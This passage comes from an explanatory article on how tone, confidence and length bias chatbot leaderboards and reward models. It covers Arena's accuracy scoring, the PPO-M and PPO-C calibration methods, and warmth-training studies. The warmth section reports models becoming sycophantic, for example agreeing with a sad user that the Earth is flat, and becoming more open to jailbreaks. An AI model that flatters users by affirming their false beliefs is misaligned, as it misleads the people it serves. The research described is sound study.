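| Hedging, assertiveness, agreement with the user | No recorded term |
| Factual accuracy | Optional, off by default |

Readers can see how much the existing controls matter, because Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without them.

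Tone preferences could also affect a newer ranking through reward models. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEvals on 30 July 2026 to rank chatbots with reward models based on millions of votes. If these models penalise hedges as other reward models do, a chatbot that hedges will rank lower even if nobody votes against it.

### When a confident answer deserves to win

Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one confident and one hedged answer. In 400 pairs only the confident answer is right, in 100 only the hedged one is right, and in 500 they are equally accurate. A voter who cares only about correctness, and splits the equal pairs evenly, picks the confident answer 65% of the time. A voter who ignores correctness and likes confidence could also pick it 65% of the time.

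| Pairs | Number | Confident answer wins, accuracy-only voter | Confident answer wins, tone-only voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the confident answer is right | 400 | 400 | 260 |
| Only the hedged answer is right | 100 | 0 | 65 |
| Equally accurate | 500 | 250 | 325 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 650 |

A regression with a term for confidence but none for correctness can't distinguish these voters. If the chatbots are otherwise equal, the coefficient for both voters is ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62, equivalent to about 108 leaderboard points. Setting the coefficient to zero would remove a bias from the tone-only voter's choices but real accuracy from the accuracy-only voter's. A chatbot that sounds confident when it is right would then lose credit for some of its correct answers.

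The adjustment would also give developers an incentive to hedge unnecessarily. A developer could add "probably" to every answer, including those that are certainly correct. With voters who judge only accuracy, the chatbot would win as often as before, but its adjusted score would rise because it had won without the supposed advantage of a confident tone.

Pairs of equally accurate answers show how the voters differ. If the regression also includes a term for which answer is right, the confidence coefficient falls to zero for the accuracy-only voter and stays at 0.62 for the tone-only voter. This requires someone to check the answers first, and any checking errors will leave some of the reward for accuracy in the confidence term.

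The same problem arises with length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. When practising lawyers compared two of these documents, they chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But the document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons.

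To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, this time with a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the excellent one. If the original documents had 1,000 and 700 words, the new version had about 1,300. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Let L be the advantage of being longer and Q the advantage that remains, both in percentage points. If being shorter costs as much as being longer gains, then

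50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the excellent document's original advantage, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

The lawyers may have had good reason to prefer longer documents, because extra words can cover exceptions that a client needs to know about. Lengthening a document may also have changed its quality. In either case, a length control would remove the whole 13.3 points, just as a confidence control would remove credit for any accuracy that goes with a confident tone.

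### Scoring accuracy directly

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that measures accuracy instead of using style as a proxy for inaccuracy. As Arena describes it, the system takes a sample of votes and extracts the individual claims from both answers. It discards any that can't be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. The average probability for an answer is p̄, and the accuracy result for answer A is

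σ((p̄_A − p̄_B) / τ)

where the constant τ makes these results vary as much as the human votes do. Arena then chooses the chatbots' strengths to minimise

(1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_accuracy + a small penalty on large strengths

Each L measures how poorly the strengths fit one kind of result. Arena sets w at 25%, and leaderboard visitors can't change it.

Arena has checked more than 2 million claims in this way, and about 87% of those in its text votes were true. Chatbots' accuracy scores were only weakly positively correlated with their preference scores. As accuracy is given more weight in the ranking, OpenAI's GPT models and Grok models mostly rise or stay in place, while Claude and Gemini models mostly fall or stay in place. Tone may explain some of this, but so may length, since an answer with more claims can seem more thorough while containing more mistakes.

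This method doesn't penalise a chatbot for being confident and right, but it can be unfair to a useful answer, because an answer with one true claim beats one with nine true claims and one false one. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a correct answer, so Arena relies on the human votes to penalise chatbots that say nothing. Arena acknowledges that the checks are more pedantic than the average person.

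Hedges are another difficulty, and Arena describes no special treatment for them. If the system drops "probably" when it extracts a claim, a chatbot's accuracy score will fall as much for a hedged false claim as for one stated as certain, even though the hedge warned the reader.

### Training chatbots to state their confidence accurately

Developers can also change the rewards that teach chatbots to sound confident. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tests two methods of reward calibration, which tries to counter reward models' preference for confident answers by rewarding high confidence only when the answer is good.

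The first method, PPO-M, changes the reward model, R. (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the chatbot.) It takes pairs of chosen and rejected answers, adds high and low confidence scores to each, and minimises

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The reward model therefore learns to prefer high confidence with a chosen answer and low confidence with a rejected one.

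The other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement from the answer, obtains a reward r̂ for the rest, and compares this with a running average of recent rewards, Δ. If the chatbot stated a confidence of s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1.0. A good answer with r̂ = 1.5 earns 1.9 if the chatbot states 90% confidence and 1.3 if it states 30%. A poor answer with r̂ = 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.7 at 30%.

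The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model's stated confidence is 90% but only 70% of its answers are correct, its error is 20.

| Question set | Calibration error: ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C | Accuracy: ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
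|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 | 11.0% | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 91.1% | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 46.5% | 47.0% | 44.6% |
| Object counting | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 | 49.1% | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| Professional knowledge | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 | 50.5% | 50.2% | 48.0% |

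PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced calibration error on all six sets, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.5 points. General chat ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the model scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

The models were still badly overconfident on hard questions. On the arithmetic problems, the figures imply that the model's average stated confidence was at least 90% after either method, although it was right only about one time in nine.

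Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C made the models much better at recognising their own mistakes. The paper measures the chance that a model is more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Averaged over the six sets, that chance was 54.5% with ordinary PPO, 55.6% with PPO-M and 54.2% with PPO-C. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from lower confidence in general, which is closer to hedging every answer than to hedging only the doubtful ones.

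Neither method relies on knowing which answers are correct. PPO-M treats the rater's choice as the good answer, so if raters chose an answer for its assertive tone, the reward model will learn to favor high confidence for that answer. Both methods also target explicit confidence scores, so a chatbot could learn to report 60% confidence when a prompt asks for a score and still write "definitely" in ordinary conversation.

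PPO-C has another weakness, which follows from its formula. For an answer that will probably earn an above-average reward, the best confidence to state is always 100%, and for one that will probably earn less it is always 0%. When a developer can check the answers, a squared penalty avoids this problem. Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and subtract (s − y)² from the reward. If the chance of being correct is q, the average penalty is

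q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s²

which is smallest when s = q. A chatbot with a 70% chance of being right then does best by saying so. This penalty is known as the Brier score, and it works only for questions with answers that someone can verify.

### Training for warmth

Training a chatbot to be friendlier can make it less accurate, even when the training examples are meant to change only its style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

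The researchers compared the original and warm models on four sets of questions with known answers.

| Test | Increase in error rate after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All four, average | 7.4 |
| All four, user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| All four, user states a false belief | 11.0 |

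The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so these increases are large. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four question sets. The warm models were also more sycophantic, being about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

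Length explains little of the increase in errors. The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but the increase was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain it either. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold versions of the same answers, the models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Simply telling models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect.

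The experiment doesn't prove that every kind of friendliness causes errors. The warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informal wording, so the models may have learned to agree with people. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals, and some of the others may have softened a correction. The models also learned from rewritten answers rather than preference votes, so the results don't show how many errors come from training on votes that reward warmth.

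Better training examples may avoid some of the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on conversations in which someone disagrees kindly. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that ordinary warmth training made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into producing harmful material. Training on conversations that paired disagreeable users with warm, calming replies reduced this vulnerability. Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase in vulnerability from warmth training on their own test of harmful requests, so the safety effect may depend on the training data or the kind of attack.

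### Changing how people rate answers

Expert raters can catch errors that crowdworkers miss. Wu and Aji's better-educated judges penalised answers with planted errors more heavily than crowdworkers did. But experts still respond to presentation. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had a median of 10 years' experience, yet those who judged the longer replacements chose them over the excellent documents 56.3% of the time. Experts are also expensive. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' 242 hours of work at about $48,500.

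Fact-checking aids could help raters who lack time or knowledge. Before voting, a rater might see a list of the claims in each answer, with evidence for and against them. Arena argues that AI models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, but it uses its checks to adjust the ranking, not to inform voters. An aid that looks up the listed claims should be less sensitive to tone than an AI judge that reads the whole answer. It could still mislead raters if it accepts invented evidence, which fooled AI judges much more often than confident wording did. A test would show the list to a random half of the raters and measure whether they reward confidence less than the other half.

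Separate scores for accuracy and tone would show why an answer won. Different people should score each one, to avoid the priming effect that Hosking and colleagues described. Raters could score tone while experts or an automated system checked the facts, and a leaderboard could then combine the two scores using published weights.

*JudgmentBench* suggests that scoring documents against a list of criteria may be slower than choosing between two documents, and not obviously better. Lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes for each evaluation with criteria, compared with 1.9 minutes for each direct choice. Their scores matched the intended order of quality 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for direct choices. The criteria may have been too coarse, since documents of different intended quality received the same points on about three quarters of them.

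However, the intended order is an imperfect standard for comparing the two methods, because raters who always chose the longer document would have matched it 99.3% of the time. Scoring may have matched it less often partly because length had less influence on the scores.

### Friendliness as a bias or a legitimate preference

Anyone who removes the effect of friendliness from a ranking assumes that voters shouldn't reward it. Arena rejects that assumption for style in general, because communicating well is part of what a chatbot is for. Someone who asks for comfort after a bad day can reasonably choose the kinder answer, and a ranking adjusted for friendliness would be a worse guide for that person. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that deciding what to treat as a confounder, an influence that the analyst should remove, partly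 depends on interpretation.

The case for treating friendliness as a bias is that voters may not know when they are giving up accuracy for it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people agreed with wrong answers more often when the tone was warm, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that a warmer chatbot may also give more wrong answers. A voter who picks the friendlier answer to a medical question may believe it is also more accurate.

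Researchers could test whether voters are making this mistake by telling them how accurate each answer is before they choose. If voters still prefer the friendly answer when both are equally accurate, they want friendliness for its own sake, and removing its effect from the ranking would ignore a real preference. If the preference disappears, they had probably been using friendliness as a sign of accuracy. Some voters might choose a friendly answer that they know is wrong, and people running a leaderboard for medical advice would have good reason to discount those votes.

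Until such a test exists, a sentiment-controlled ranking seems more useful as an option than as the default. Cheerful wording helps in only some conversations, so a single adjustment would be too large for some requests and too small for others. Publishing rankings with and without the adjustment, as Arena already does for length and markdown, would let readers who want only information ignore friendliness.
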